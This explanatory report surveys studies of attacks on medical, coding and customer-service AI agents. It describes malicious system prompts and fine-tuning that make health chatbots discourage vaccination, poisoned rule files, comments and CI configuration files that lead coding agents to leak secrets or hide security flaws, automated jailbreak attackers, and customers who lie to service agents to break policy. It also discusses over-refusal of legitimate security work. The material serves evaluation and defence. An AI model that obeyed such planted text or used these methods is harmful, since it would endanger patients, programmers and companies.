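A dishonest company could also write harmful instructions for its own health chatbot, or an intruder could change the instructions of an honest company's chatbot. Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025) tested such attacks in *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*. They took real patient notes from MIMIC-III, a database of hospital records, and asked models for advice on vaccination, medication and diagnostic tests. Each model answered once under normal instructions and once under malicious instructions to discourage vaccination, suggest harmful drug combinations and recommend unnecessary scans.

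| Model | Advised vaccination: normal / malicious | Suggested a dangerous drug pair: normal / malicious |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 88% / 6% | 1% / 61% |
| GPT-4 | 100% / 4% | 0.5% / 81% |
| Llama-3.3 70B | 99.5% / 2.5% | 3% / 86% |
| Llama-2 70B | 8% / 0.5% | 1.5% / 83% |
| PMC-Llama 13B | 36% / 12% | 2.5% / 11% |

These estimates are much more precise than the ones from five runs. For example, the 95% interval for GPT-4's dangerous drug pairs runs from 75% to 86%. Some results need to be compared with the control, which used the normal instructions. Llama-2 70B advised vaccination for only 8% of patients in the control, so its rate of 0.5% under attack mostly reflects advice that was already poor.

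PMC-Llama, a model specialised in medicine, looks the safest of the five on drug pairs. Yang and colleagues attribute this to its poor ability to follow instructions of any kind. A hospital that chose it for its low attack success rate would get a model that also struggles with legitimate instructions.

Newer models were not consistently harder to attack. GPT-4o suggested fewer dangerous drug pairs than GPT-4 under malicious instructions, but it recommended X-rays for 90% of patients, compared with 63% for GPT-4. All of these models are now old. Developers train models to follow the instructions of whoever sets up the product, but these models did not reliably refuse when those instructions were harmful.

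Patients who use such a chatbot can't easily notice, because they don't see its instructions. *Assessing the system instruction vulnerabilities of large language models* (2025) describes chatbots that researchers built to spread health disinformation, using hidden instructions of the same kind. They could do this with models that developers rent out and in OpenAI's GPT Store, where members of the public offered customised versions of ChatGPT.

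Yang and colleagues also fine-tuned models, which means they trained existing models further on a smaller set of examples. After training on examples with harmful answers, GPT-4o advised vaccination for 20% of patients and suggested dangerous drug pairs for 60%, with no malicious instruction in the conversation. Its scores on standard medical exams hardly changed. In eight of nine comparisons, versions trained on harmful examples scored less than four percentage points apart from versions trained on clean ones. A hospital that checked a supplier's model only with exam questions could easily miss the tampering.

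### Pressure from the person typing

A user can also push a model into a false statement by insisting on it. Researchers call a model's tendency to agree with its user sycophancy. *Cross-modal bias in medical vision-language models* reviews a test called EchoBench, in which models look at a medical image and a confident user asks them to confirm a wrong answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best among the commercial models but still gave up a correct answer in 46% of trials. GPT-4.1 did so in 59%. Some models built for medicine exceeded 95%, partly because they were poor at following instructions in general.

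Posing as a senior physician was the most effective form of pressure. An unverified job title is a weak reason for a model to change its answer, although deferring to physicians is often sensible because they usually know more than patients and sometimes know things that the image doesn't show. A fair test would include users who correct real mistakes, because a model that never changed its answer would score perfectly on EchoBench but would also reject a doctor's valid corrections.

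Lack of medical knowledge is only part of the problem. *When helpfulness backfires* (2025) argues that models comply with medically illogical requests because their training puts too much weight on being helpful. Mass General Brigham, the hospital group that led the study, reports in *Large Language Models Prioritize Helpfulness Over Accuracy in Medical Contexts* that models such as GPT-4 consistently complied with requests that would produce false medical information.

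Some users want to spread false information to others. *Evaluating DeepSeek in Real-World Clinical Scenarios on Performance and Safeguards* (November 2026) describes a test in which researchers asked seven models, including DeepSeek-R1, to write disinformation based on misleading claims from particular medical specialties. All seven were substantially vulnerable. In this case the user is the attacker and the text harms people who read it later, so a clinician supervising a hospital's assistant would never see the harm.

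### False facts in the record

An assistant that summarises notes can do harm without obeying any planted instruction, just by repeating a false recommendation from a discharge note.

Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable*, tested how readily models accept something that doesn't exist. They wrote 300 short patient cases, which physicians checked, and put one invented detail in each. Examples in HealthDay's *AI chatbots easily misled by fake medical info* include a lab test called "serum neurostatin" and a symptom called "cardiac spiral sign". The researchers counted a failure whenever the model elaborated on the invented detail. One model described the fictitious Helkand disease as a rare genetic disorder that causes diarrhoea.

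The researchers collected 5,400 answers from six models, including some answers to prompts that contained a warning. Without the warning, failure rates ranged from 50% to 82%. GPT-4o did best. Minimizing the randomness in the models' output made no significant difference, which suggests that the errors were not just unlucky word choices. Shorter cases produced slightly more failures than longer ones with the same medical content.

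Invented terms make grading easier, because a nonexistent disease has no correct explanation. But the failure rate doesn't measure how often a model gives dangerous advice, since a model that explains a fictitious lab test may still recommend the right treatment. This kind of stress test is relevant to honest mistakes as well as attacks, because a doctor's typing error could mislead a model in the same way as an attacker's invention.

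The team at Mount Sinai, a medical school and hospital group in New York, then ran a much larger test with real documents. *The Lancet Digital Health* published the results in February 2026. Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?* describes three kinds of material: hospital discharge notes with one false recommendation added, health myths from the social media site Reddit, and 300 short cases written by physicians. In one discharge note, the false recommendation was to drink cold milk to treat bleeding from an inflamed oesophagus. Several models accepted it as ordinary medical guidance.

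HealthExec's *Large-language AI models aren't immune to medical misinformation* reports that researchers tested 20 models with more than 3.4 million prompts, and *Multilayered Epistemic Disruption in AI-Driven Health Misinformation* gives the same figures. Mount Sinai's own announcement mentions nine models and more than a million prompts. In either case, most of the prompts are reworded versions of the same claims. The researchers presented every claim in eleven versions, one neutral and ten that each used a named logical fallacy, such as circular reasoning or an appeal to authority. If each of 20 models saw each version once, a single false claim would produce 220 prompts, and 3.4 million prompts would come from about 15,000 claims.

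The models accepted false claims more often from discharge notes than from social media, according to Khaleej Times' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026). One explanation is that they are more likely to accept claims written in a clinical style. But the discharge notes also contained newly invented recommendations, while the Reddit material consisted of common myths, which the models' training data may well have included corrections of. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to put the same false claim in both kinds of document.

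The comparison between the eleven versions is cleaner because the claim stays the same. Most of the fallacies made the models less likely to accept it. Dennstädt, in *Medical False Statements*, reports that an appeal to popularity, which argues that a claim is true because many people believe it, lowered acceptance by almost 20 percentage points. An appeal to authority raised acceptance. *Accessing LLM Vulnerability to Medical Misinformation* reports that a slippery-slope argument, which warns that one step will lead to a disaster, also raised it. Larger models accepted fewer false claims, with some exceptions.

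Models may treat clumsy rhetoric as a sign that something is wrong. If so, an attacker would do better to write a plain sentence in a doctor's voice than to argue.

Material can also sway a model without being false or disguised. *AI chatbot treatment recommendations are swayed by drug ads* (Shryock, 2026) describes a test of 12 models on 33 cases written by physicians. The models chose a particular drug in 35% of their answers. When the researchers added a clearly labelled advertisement for that drug, the figure rose to 47.6%, so the label did not stop the advertisement from affecting the models' recommendations. The extra choices are not necessarily dangerous, because the advertised drug may be a reasonable treatment.

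### How much a warning helps

The simplest remedy is to warn the model. In the test with invented terms, the researchers added one line to the prompt reminding the model that the information might be inaccurate. The average failure rate across the six models fell from 66% to 44%, and GPT-4o's fell by more than half, from 53% to 23%. Mount Sinai's *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation, Study Finds* quotes one of the researchers as saying that the reminder cut errors nearly in half, but the average reduction was one-third.

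Omar and several of the same colleagues later tested GPT-5 in *New Model, Old Risks?* (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2025). They found no improvement over GPT-4o in a separate test of whether a patient's social background changed the model's decisions. A machine-generated summary of the study by the vendor OwnYourAI, *New model, old risks*, gives GPT-5's failure rate on invented medical details as 65% without a warning and 7.67% with one. If these figures are right, GPT-5 failed more often than GPT-4o without the warning, but the warning reduced its failures much more.

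A newer experiment, reported in *Safety reminders reduce unsafe choices in a clinical AI study* (Nordqvist, 2026), covered harmful decisions more directly. Twenty models received prepared clinical instructions with and without a brief safety reminder. The reminder reduced potentially harmful choices in 19 of them.

| What the researchers counted | Models | Without warning | With warning |
|---|---|---|---|
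| Elaborating on an invented detail | Average of six models, published August 2025 | 66% | 44% |
| Elaborating on an invented detail | GPT-4o | 53% | 23% |
| Elaborating on an invented detail | GPT-5, as OwnYourAI reports | 65% | 8% |
| Making a potentially harmful choice | 20 models, published September 2026 | 16.6% | 10.1% |

A developer can easily add a warning without retraining the model, so there is a good case for using one. But about six in ten of the harmful choices remained in the 2026 experiment. The experiment measured answers to prepared instructions, so it does not show how many patients a warning would protect in a working hospital.

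A warning probably works best when the model has enough knowledge to notice the problem. If a model has never come across serum neurostatin, a reminder to be careful may be enough to make it flag the term as unfamiliar. A false but plausible dose is harder to catch. Suppose a referral lists 10 milligrams of a drug twice a day, when the real prescription is once a day. Both doses may be normal, so the model could not find the error from medical knowledge alone and would need to check the original prescription.

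The warning could also harm patients with unusual conditions, because a model warned about errors may question rare diseases and new tests that are real. The benign control for serum neurostatin would be a real lab test that few doctors have heard of. A developer should measure how often the warning makes the model question that test.

Two psychologists at the University of Cambridge, Sander van der Linden and Yara Kyrychenko, have proposed a different approach to training in a commentary on the Lancet Digital Health study. According to HealthExec, developers would fine-tune a model on false health claims while instructing it to produce misinformation. The hope is that the model will associate such claims with the instruction and become more likely to reject them without it. The approach would need careful testing, given how much damage Yang and colleagues did by fine-tuning models on harmful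 answers.

### High averages and single failures

The experiments so far each look at one or two weaknesses. In *A Multi-Domain Red Teaming Framework for Safety, Robustness, and Fairness Evaluation* (May 2026), Feier, Kocaman and colleagues tried to cover medical work more broadly. Three clinicians prepared 1,500 scenarios, and the team picked 690 at random. The scenarios span nine areas, including clinical accuracy, medical errors, privacy and bias. Many contain a deliberate complication, such as missing context, conflicting details or a change in the patient's demographic group.

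The researchers tested eleven models on the scenarios and scored the answers from 0 to 1 using a seven-part rubric. The averages ranged from 0.791 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.984 for a model called X-BAI. GPT-5 scored 0.979 and Claude Opus 4.1 scored 0.973. These scores measure the overall quality of the answers, not attack success rates, so an average of 0.97 does not mean that 3% of attacks succeeded. Some of the complications, such as missing context, also occur in clinics without an attacker.

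Even so, three models scored zero on at least one scenario, including Claude Opus 4.1, despite its high average. Feier and colleagues argue that the worst answers matter more than the average, because one missed emergency can outweigh many good answers. This is a sound reason to look at the failures, but the single lowest score is a poor way to rank models because it can depend on one unlucky answer or one grading mistake. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a much older model, had the same lowest score as GPT-5, 0.53, although its average was only 0.887. The share of answers below an agreed safety threshold would be a steadier measure.

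The grading is another reason for doubt, because GPT-5 gave the initial scores, including those for its own answers. People then reviewed 760 answers, about 10% of the total, including all the high-risk cases. They found that the automated scores were often too generous when a sympathetic tone hid a missing safety step. Most of the corrections involved topics such as suicidal thoughts, chest pain and drug interactions. An ordinary test graded only by a model would have left these mistakes in place, making the assistants look safer than they were in cases where an error could be fatal.

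All the authors work for John Snow Labs, which sells AI software for healthcare, so they have a commercial interest in how hospitals choose and test such products. The scores may still be right, but an independent team with a different judge should repeat the work before a hospital uses the ranking to choose a model.

### Products that patients and clinicians use

These results come from tests of models, so a hospital can't simply apply them to the assistant it has bought. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) describes a test of a real product, a widely used assistant that launched in January 2026 and gives the general public health advice, including how urgently they need care. The researchers found that it may fail to direct users to emergency care in a significant number of serious cases. They also had serious concerns about its safeguards for people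 in a suicidal crisis. *Nature Medicine* published the study in February, and Mount Sinai calls it the first independent safety evaluation of the product.

Nobody tried to mislead the assistant in this test, so its failures are ordinary errors. A stress test of the same product would need benign controls to separate these errors from failures that an attacker caused.

Tools that write clinical notes need a somewhat different test, because a clinician usually has to approve the note. The Lancet Digital Health study shows that models can repeat a false recommendation from a discharge note, but it doesn't show how often a doctor would miss such a statement and let it into a patient's record. To find out, a hospital could add one false statement to each referral in a simulated set and run the referrals through the tool with its normal settings. It would then count the false statements in the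 drafts and in the signed notes. If 20 of 100 drafts contained the false statement and 15 of the signed notes still did, the clinicians would have caught only a quarter of the errors.

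## Can a coding assistant be turned against its user or used to do harm?

A coding assistant can be used to do harm or turned against its user, and a test of one risk provides little evidence about the other. A malicious user may ask for harmful software or a destructive command, which the assistant should refuse. An attacker may also plant instructions in a project that the assistant reads while working for someone else. In that case, the assistant should finish the user's work without following the planted instructions.

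### When the user asks for harmful code

An assistant that agrees to write a harmful program may still write one that doesn't work, so testers have to check the result as well as the reply. In *RedCodeAgent*, Guo, Xie and colleagues (2025) built an automated attacker for such tests and gave it three sets of requests. The largest has 810 requests for risky operations, such as deleting a protected system file, across 27 kinds of risk. The other two have 160 and 182 requests for malicious programs.

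The attacker is a language model, GPT-4o mini. For each request, it looks up the three most similar successes in its memory, favoring short ones. It can then send the request unchanged or rework it with a tool first. Some tools are general jailbreak methods, and one replaces code with different code that does the same thing. For the 810 risky operations, the coding agent works inside an isolated container, and a script checks whether the harm happened, for example whether a targeted file is gone. If the attempt failed, the attacker receives the reason and tries again, up to a fixed limit.

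The targets included Cursor and Codeium, two commercial coding assistants, and OpenCodeInterpreter, an open-source agent.

| Agent | Requests | Plain request: succeeded / refused | With the automated attacker: succeeded / refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor | 810 risky operations | 62.6% / 7.0% | 72.7% / 4.1% |
| Codeium | 810 risky operations | 61.0% / 5.9% | 69.9% / 4.3% |
| OpenCodeInterpreter | 810 risky operations | 55.5% / 14.7% | 72.5% / 7.5% |
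| OpenCodeInterpreter | 160 malicious programs | 9.4% / 90.0% | 59.1% / 34.0% |

Cursor carried out more than 60% of the risky operations when the requests were undisguised. It isn't clear that an assistant should always refuse such requests, since an administrator may have good reason to delete a protected file on her own machine. The requests for malicious programs are a better test of refusal. OpenCodeInterpreter refused 90% of them when they were stated plainly, but only 34% after the attacker reworked them.

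The script is needed because some attempts are neither refused nor successful. Several older jailbreak methods garbled the request, which made the agents less useful to an attacker. One of them, AutoDAN, cut the success rate on OpenCodeInterpreter's risky operations from 55.5% to 29.3%. For the set of 182 requests, by contrast, the grader only searched the answers for certain keywords. Its success and refusal rates add up to 100%, so any answer that didn't look like a refusal counted as a success, even if the code was useless.

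The plain requests also had only one try each. When Guo and colleagues gave the older methods up to three rounds, the best of them reached 59.1% on OpenCodeInterpreter's risky operations, well below the automated attacker's 72.5%. Repeated attempts therefore explain some of the automated attacker's lead, but choosing the right tool for each request probably explains more. About 91% of the attacker's successes took four steps or fewer. All of the assistants date from around 2024, so the rates are a poor guide to how current versions would behave.

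### Refusing legitimate security work

In coding, over-refusal can affect people whose job is to prevent attacks. A company's security tester may ask for a program that breaks into a server to test whether her own server is vulnerable, but a criminal could send the same request.

Developers publish system cards with their models to describe tests and safeguards, and these cards cover both over-refusal and failures to refuse. In the card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports that the model refused malicious requests in Claude Code, the company's coding agent, much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 did. It also refused legitimate requests more often, so some of the safety gain may have come from the model being more cautious in general.

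Newer and stronger models don't always do better. Claude Mythos 5's coding-safety scores fell between those of two earlier models, Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview, according to Anthropic's June 2026 card. The September card for Mythos 5.1 covers general requests as well as coding. Anthropic found that the model rarely refused harmless requests on sensitive subjects, but gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models.

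An assistant can try to reduce both errors by asking what the code is for. Sonnet 5 does this earlier in a conversation than previous models did. The question helps honest users who forgot to explain their purpose, but a criminal can claim to be a tester. A developer can also offer different safeguards to different customers. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that Anthropic's two newest products are the same underlying model, and that Mythos has looser safeguards, mainly in biology and cybersecurity. Separate versions let a developer decide what to allow based partly on who the customer is, which is stronger evidence than what the customer says in a chat.

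### How a sentence becomes a security breach

When a planted instruction fools an ordinary chatbot, the chatbot produces bad text that the user can still read and reject. A coding agent can run commands, and Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Agentic AI Coding Assistants Become the Attacker's Shell* that this makes prompt injection a problem of system security as well as model safety.

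The stranger's bug report from the opening section shows how damage can spread from a single sentence. The agent runs with the programmer's permissions, and her computer probably holds passwords for her employer's servers and keys for publishing new versions of the software. One command can send these to an outside address in under a second, and nobody can undo it. With a publishing key, the attacker can alter the program that customers install and harm people who have never used an AI assistant.

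Programmers can approve each command by hand, but an agent may run dozens of commands for one task, and many tools let programmers turn off the approval prompts. Liu and colleagues also describe published security flaws that let attackers bypass these prompts. A planted instruction could make GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's coding assistant, turn on automatic approval. In Claude Code, a malicious settings file could run code before the programmer saw the warning about trusting the project.

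The agent's abilities save the attacker work. Ordinary malicious software follows a fixed script and may stop if a file isn't where its author expected. In one case, a planted instruction told an assistant to look for cloud passwords without saying how. The assistant began searching the whole disk, then switched to the user's home folder because that was more efficient.

Planted text can arrive in a project's files, a web page or a message the assistant has been asked to summarise. It can also come in a rule file or a skill, both of which are written guidance that programmers download to make an assistant work better. Liu and colleagues cite a scan in which the security company Snyk examined 3,984 skills from public collections and found critical security problems in 13.4%.

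The same team built AIShellJack, a test of poisoned rule files, in 2025. It contains 314 malicious instructions covering 70 known attack techniques, such as stealing passwords or creating new user accounts. The researchers loaded a poisoned rule file into Cursor or GitHub Copilot, gave the assistant a normal programming task in one of five real projects, and recorded which commands it ran. Attack success rates ranged from 41% to 84% and were similar across programming languages.

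These rates are for mid-2025 versions of both products. The test also favored the attacker, because an assistant is supposed to follow a rule file that its user has installed. To resist, it has to detect that an instruction goes beyond what a rule file should contain. Blocking the assistant from running commands didn't fully solve the problem, because it could still write the harmful step into the project's code, which the programmer would later run.

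### Did the agent tell anyone?

*Beyond the Payload* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, August 2026) measured both how often planted attacks succeeded and how often the agent noticed them, since an agent can avoid an attack by luck without noticing it, or notice it only after the damage is done. The attack success rate was the share of runs in which a secret file reached a test server. The alert rate was the share in which the agent explicitly identified the planted material as suspicious, warned the user or refused to run it.

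A late alert is still useful, because a programmer who learns that her passwords have leaked can change them the same day. If she isn't told, the attacker may have access for months. If an agent avoids a trap without mentioning it, the trap also stays in the project for the next person.

The researchers took 20 real projects and planted code in each that would copy the secret file to the server. They tested each project with every combination of four programming tasks, four ways of phrasing the request, three sets of extra guidance for the agent and two ways of hiding the code, for a total of 1,920 runs. GPT-4o judged whether the agent had raised an alert. People checked 192 of its verdicts and found it had identified 17 of 20 real alerts and reported three false ones.

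The planted material was working code that gave the agent no orders, so the attack isn't, strictly speaking, prompt injection. A programmer who ran the project's tests by hand would have triggered it too. The study measures whether an agent is as cautious as a careful programmer before running a stranger's code, which is a different ability from ignoring a stranger's instructions.

For Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, with the model GPT-5.4, the task made a large difference:

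| Task | Attack success rate, per run | Alert rate, per run |
|---|---|---|
| Run the project's tests | 45.5% | 9.4% |
| Install and build the project | 24.9% | 34.9% |
| Add a feature | 14.8% | 1.5% |
| Fix a bug | 8.6% | 1.3% |

Zhu and colleagues explain that an agent checks the build file when installing a project but executes the test files when running tests. This may be right, but the planted code was in the build file for the installation task and in a test file for the other three, so its location could also account for some of the difference. The comparison between running tests and fixing bugs avoids this problem because the code was in a test file both times. An agent that fixes a bug usually runs fewer of the tests and may never reach the planted code.

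In some runs the agent executed the file without opening it. The study's figures for one group of 159 runs that involved running tests imply that this happened in about 12 of the 71 successful attacks. Being better at reading code would not have helped the agent in those cases.

Adding security rules to the agent's guidance raised the alert rate from 10.1% to 14.8%, but the attack success rate fell only from 25.5% to 22.3%, a drop that could be due to chance. Zhu and colleagues say the warnings often came too late. They suggest a light check for routine edits and a stronger one before the agent executes anything, similar to Claude Code's auto mode.

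### Comparing agents on the same task

The researchers also gave the test-running task to other agents. With the plainest phrasing, the attack succeeded in 51.3% of runs for Codex with GPT-5.4 and 12.5% for Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6, based on about 40 runs each. The table combines all four phrasings, for about 160 runs per agent.

| Agent and model | Attack success rate, per run | Alert rate, per run |
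|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5.4 | 44.7% | 8.2% |
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 41.9% | 10.6% |
| OpenCode with GPT-5.4 | 13.1% | 2.5% |
| Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 | 12.2% | 11.5% |

The leak and alert rates limit how often data could have leaked without the user being alerted. Codex with GPT-5.4 leaked the file in 71 of 159 runs and raised 13 alerts. Even if every alert came in a run where the file leaked, at least 58 runs (36%) leaked it without alerting the user. Claude Code leaked the file in 19 of 156 runs and raised 18 alerts, so the number of silent leaks could be anywhere from 1 to 19. A study that reported how many runs had both a leak and an alert would settle this.

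The attack succeeded more than three times as often against GPT-5.4 in Codex as against the same model in OpenCode, an open-source agent. The software around a model, which controls what the model sees and how it goes about a task, evidently has a large effect on whether an attack succeeds.

These results don't establish that Claude Code is the safest of the four, however, because an agent that gives up early is less likely to reach the trap. Across all four tasks, the study counts none of Claude Code's 610 usable runs as having completed the task, compared with 37% for Codex with GPT-5.4 and 21% for OpenCode. These completion figures are doubtful. A scoring fault may explain Claude Code's zero, and elsewhere the paper gives Codex a rate of 64.3% in what seems to be the same setting.

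An agent can look cautious when it is only doing less. Very terse requests lowered Codex's attack success rate from 25.8% to 20.5%. In one matched pair of runs, the agent given the terse request was no more suspicious than the other, but it ran two test commands instead of six and stopped before it reached the planted code. Zhu and colleagues therefore also report the share of runs in which the agent both finished the task and kept the file safe. For Codex, this was 34.9% when the task was to run the tests.

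### Planting a weakness for later

An attacker can do harm through a coding assistant without getting it to run anything. If the assistant writes a program with a security hole, the attacker can exploit the hole once the company puts the program into use.

Munir, Quinzan and Roberts (October 2026), in *Hidden in the Comments*, tested whether comments in a program could lead AI models to write insecure code. Comments are notes for programmers that the computer ignores. The researchers gave ten small open models 700 unfinished pieces of a web application, each with a comment describing an insecure way to complete it. Between 77.4% and 92.3% of the completed programs contained a weakness of at least medium severity, compared with 1.7% to 5.1% in 700 ordinary programming tasks.

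The comments didn't cause all of that gap. All the unfinished code in the attack set handled input from a website's visitors, where security holes usually arise, whereas most of the ordinary tasks gave the model little chance to create one. Munir and colleagues acknowledge that the ratio combines the effect of the comment with the effect of the task. A better control would use the same unfinished code with a comment that asks for a secure version.

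The researchers' request told the models to complete every part that such a comment marked. The user had therefore given the comments authority, and nothing showed the model that a stranger had written them. This makes the experiment a better test of whether a model will write insecure code when told to than of whether it can tell a stranger's words from its user's. The results are still useful, because programmers do ask assistants to finish the marked parts of files they have copied from elsewhere.

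The researchers used automated tools to identify insecure programs. One tool looked for patterns that might overlap with what the comments requested, so they repeated the count without it. The rate stayed between about 62% and 79% for eight of the models and fell to between 46% and 54% for the other two. Training models to follow instructions made little difference, with the six trained this way averaging 84.5% and the other four 86.5%.

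These models have between 3 and 13 billion parameters, far fewer than a leading assistant would have, and probably had much less safety training. Munir and colleagues give one example from a larger model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which refused a direct request to write code with a particular weakness but wrote it when a comment in unfinished code described the same aim. One example can't show how often this happens, but it suggests that a model that refuses a request in conversation may still fulfill it when completing code.

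The same month, *NameTrap* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presented an attack that uses no instruction. The attacker only renames things, such as variables and functions, in a file that other programmers will use. The new names suggest, for example, that some input has already been checked. The file works exactly as before and contains no security hole, but an assistant that continues it may rely on the misleading names and leave out a check.

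Six agents, all running the same open model, wrote the weakness the attacker wanted in 22.5% to 56.0% of attempts. The researchers had first let each agent complete the original files ten times and kept only files that never produced the weakness. That makes the starting rate look like zero, but a file that produces the weakness 10% of the time would still pass this filter 35% of the time. Random names, a more informative control, led to the weakness in 5.6% to 20% of attempts, depending on the agent, and the attacker's names added 13 to 36 percentage points.

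A defence that searches for planted orders would find nothing in such a file. Seven security scanners also reported none of the intended weaknesses, since the file didn't contain them yet. As with the travel agency's false note, the attacker succeeds by misinforming the assistant. The obvious place to catch the problem is in the code that the assistant writes, but even there the best single scanner that Munir and colleagues tried missed about three in ten of the insecure programs.

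### Agents in automated build pipelines

Many software projects accept changes from strangers. When someone proposes a change on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, an automated pipeline can build the new version, test it and start an AI agent to review it. The agent may run unattended, and the pipeline gives it an access token, which works as a temporary password for the project. In September 2026, about 30,000 pipeline files on GitHub referred to Claude's version of this agent.

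In *GitInject*, Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues (2026) attacked these agents in real pipelines. For each run, they created a temporary project, submitted a malicious proposal, ran the pipeline and then usually checked the resulting state of the project. They tried eleven attacks, five times each, on agents built on models from several companies. For every provider, at least one serious attack succeeded.

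Where an attacker placed an instruction mattered more than how it was worded. A stranger can put an instruction in the description of a proposed change, but only three of the nine models gave in to any attack placed there. The stranger can also include a configuration file, which a project's owner normally uses to give the agent standing instructions. The pipeline loads the stranger's file as if the owner had written it, before the review begins and before anyone has accepted the change. Seven of the models gave in to both attacks that used a configuration file. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 resisted attacks of both kinds.

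These failures are only partly due to the model. It can hardly detect that a file came from a stranger if the software presents it as the owner's. A developer could train the model to be more cautious with such files, but a more direct fix would be to stop loading configuration files from unapproved changes.

Some of the attacks stole the access token. Another kind made Claude omit a security flaw from its review. The proposed change contained a subtle flaw, and the configuration file included a false claim that a different team would check that sort of code. In a control run without the file, Claude reported the flaw. Restricting which commands an agent may run would not prevent this attack, because it works without the agent running any. The AI Now Institute, a policy research organisation, has also found that agents can be turned against their users while reviewing third-party code.

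Isbarov and colleagues also checked whether simulated tests would have predicted which attacks work in a live pipeline. They compared three such tests with 69 attack routes, 14 of which had worked in the live pipeline. AgentDojo, the best of the three, predicted that 10 of those 14 would fail, and the other two missed all 14. A simulated computer doesn't contain the access token that a real pipeline leaves in a file, so an agent that follows the attacker's order finds nothing there and appears safe. AgentDojo also predicted success for eight routes that failed in practice, because it doesn't reproduce the barriers of a real pipeline. The three tests weren't designed for pipelines, so these results don't show that simulation is unreliable in general, but a project's owner shouldn't rely on these tests to check a pipeline.

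Repeated runs on GitHub always gave the same result. Even so, five failed attempts are compatible with a true success rate as high as 43%. The researchers reported every confirmed attack to the companies, and some of the weaknesses may no longer exist.

### Why the rates can't be ranked

All five studies of planted material report how often attacks succeeded, but they don't mean the same thing by it.

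| Study | What the attacker plants | What counts as success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Orders in a rule file | The assistant runs the attacker's commands | 41% to 84% |
| Zhu and colleagues | Working code in a project | A secret file reaches a server | 12% to 45% when running tests |
| Munir and colleagues | Insecure instructions in comments | The new code has any weakness of medium severity or above | 77% to 92% |
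| Chang and colleagues | Suggestive names | The new code has the weakness the attacker chose | 22.5% to 56% |
| Isbarov and colleagues | Orders or false statements in a proposed change | Depends on the attack, such as a stolen token or a missed flaw | Seven of nine models gave in to both configuration-file attacks |

The attack with the highest success rate isn't necessarily the most dangerous. Attacks through comments reached 92%, the highest number in the table, but the models tested couldn't run commands, and none of the programs they wrote went into use. A stolen publishing key could do far more damage, even at a much lower success rate.

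The studies also chose their cases differently. Chang and colleagues released a renamed file only after it had worked in the attacker's own trial, which raises the success rate, and they discarded files that had ever produced the weakness unprompted, which lowers it. Liu and colleagues used a fixed list of 314 instructions. The models range from small open ones to the leading products of their time, and some are a year or more apart. The difference between Codex losing a file in 45% of runs in 2026 and another assistant obeying 84% of planted orders in 2025 could come from the attack, the model, the agent or the definition of success.

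Comparisons within one study are much safer if only one thing changes. Isbarov and colleagues sent identical instructions to the same model by both routes, and in ten of fourteen such pairs the configuration file worked where the description failed, which is good evidence that the route matters. A company choosing between two coding assistants could similarly give both the same tasks in the same poisoned projects, with clean copies as controls. It would then count the tasks each assistant finished, the secrets it leaked, and the leaks it reported.

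## Can a customer talk a service agent into breaking the rules?

Simulated customers have repeatedly talked service agents into breaking company rules, and agents built on 2026 models still give in fairly often. These rules are hard to enforce because the agent is usually supposed to perform the forbidden action for other customers. An airline's agent can't refuse every refund request the way a coding agent can refuse every request for malicious software. It has to use the company's policy, the booking and what the passenger says to work out who is owed a refund.

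In *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026), testers gave customer-service agents undisguised malicious goals. The agents carried out some of the goals that involved financial fraud and none of the others, probably because the same tool call pays both legitimate and fraudulent refunds. GPT-5.4 complied with 25% of the fraudulent goals, and optimised attacks raised the figure to 95%.

### Turning a service test into an attack test

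Much of the research builds on tau-bench, a 2024 test of ordinary customer service. The agent gets a company's written policy, a customer database and tools for changing it. A second language model plays a customer who wants, for example, to return an order. The test has 115 tasks set in a shop and 50 at an airline, according to Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) in *Lost in Simulation*. The agent passes if its replies include the required information and the database ends up exactly as it should. The successor, tau2-bench, adds a telecoms company. Each of its tasks requires the agent either to refuse a request or to carry one out correctly, according to *PolicyGuide* (2026).

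The customers in tau-bench don't plan how to get around the rules. In *Effective Red-Teaming of Policy-Adherent Agents*, Nakash, Kour and colleagues (2025) at IBM adapted the benchmark to test agents against customers who do. They ran the 50 airline tasks with an agent told to ignore the policy, compared its actions with the correct ones, and inspected each difference by hand for real violations, such as cancelling a non-refundable ticket. This left 20 cases in which the customer wants something the rules forbid. For the shop, they added a rule that the agent must verify a customer's identity before sensitive actions, along with a tool for doing so, which gave another 30 cases. In the resulting benchmark, tau-break, an attack succeeds only if the agent performs the forbidden action. An agent that gets confused and does nothing would fail tau-bench, but that failure doesn't help the attacker.

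The attacker, called CRAFT, divides the work among several copies of a language model. Suppose a passenger wants a refund on the airline's cheapest fare because her plans have changed. One copy reads the policy and picks out the rules that prevent the refund. Another invents circumstances in which the refund would be allowed, and a third lists facts she should avoid mentioning. The last copy talks to the agent and adjusts to its replies.

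The table shows results for the airline cases, with GPT-4o as both the attacker and the agent. Nakash and colleagues ran each case four times, and the last column counts the cases in which the agent broke the rules at least once.

| Attack | Success rate, per attempt | Cases broken in four attempts |
|---|---|---|
| CRAFT | 70.0% | 17 of 20 |
| Emotional appeals | 50.0% | 13 of 20 |
| Orders meant to override the agent's instructions | 47.5% | 14 of 20 |
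| Repeated insistence | 47.5% | 13 of 20 |
| Plain request with no strategy | 42.5% | 12 of 20 |
| Stock jailbreak | 35.0% | 10 of 20 |

The stock jailbreak succeeded slightly less often than simply asking, though the difference was six attempts out of 80 and could be chance. A company that tested its agent with this jailbreak alone would have found half the success rate that CRAFT achieved. General-purpose attacks try to make a model abandon its rules, whereas a lie written around the policy makes a forbidden request appear to follow them. A test without such lies will therefore understate the risk.

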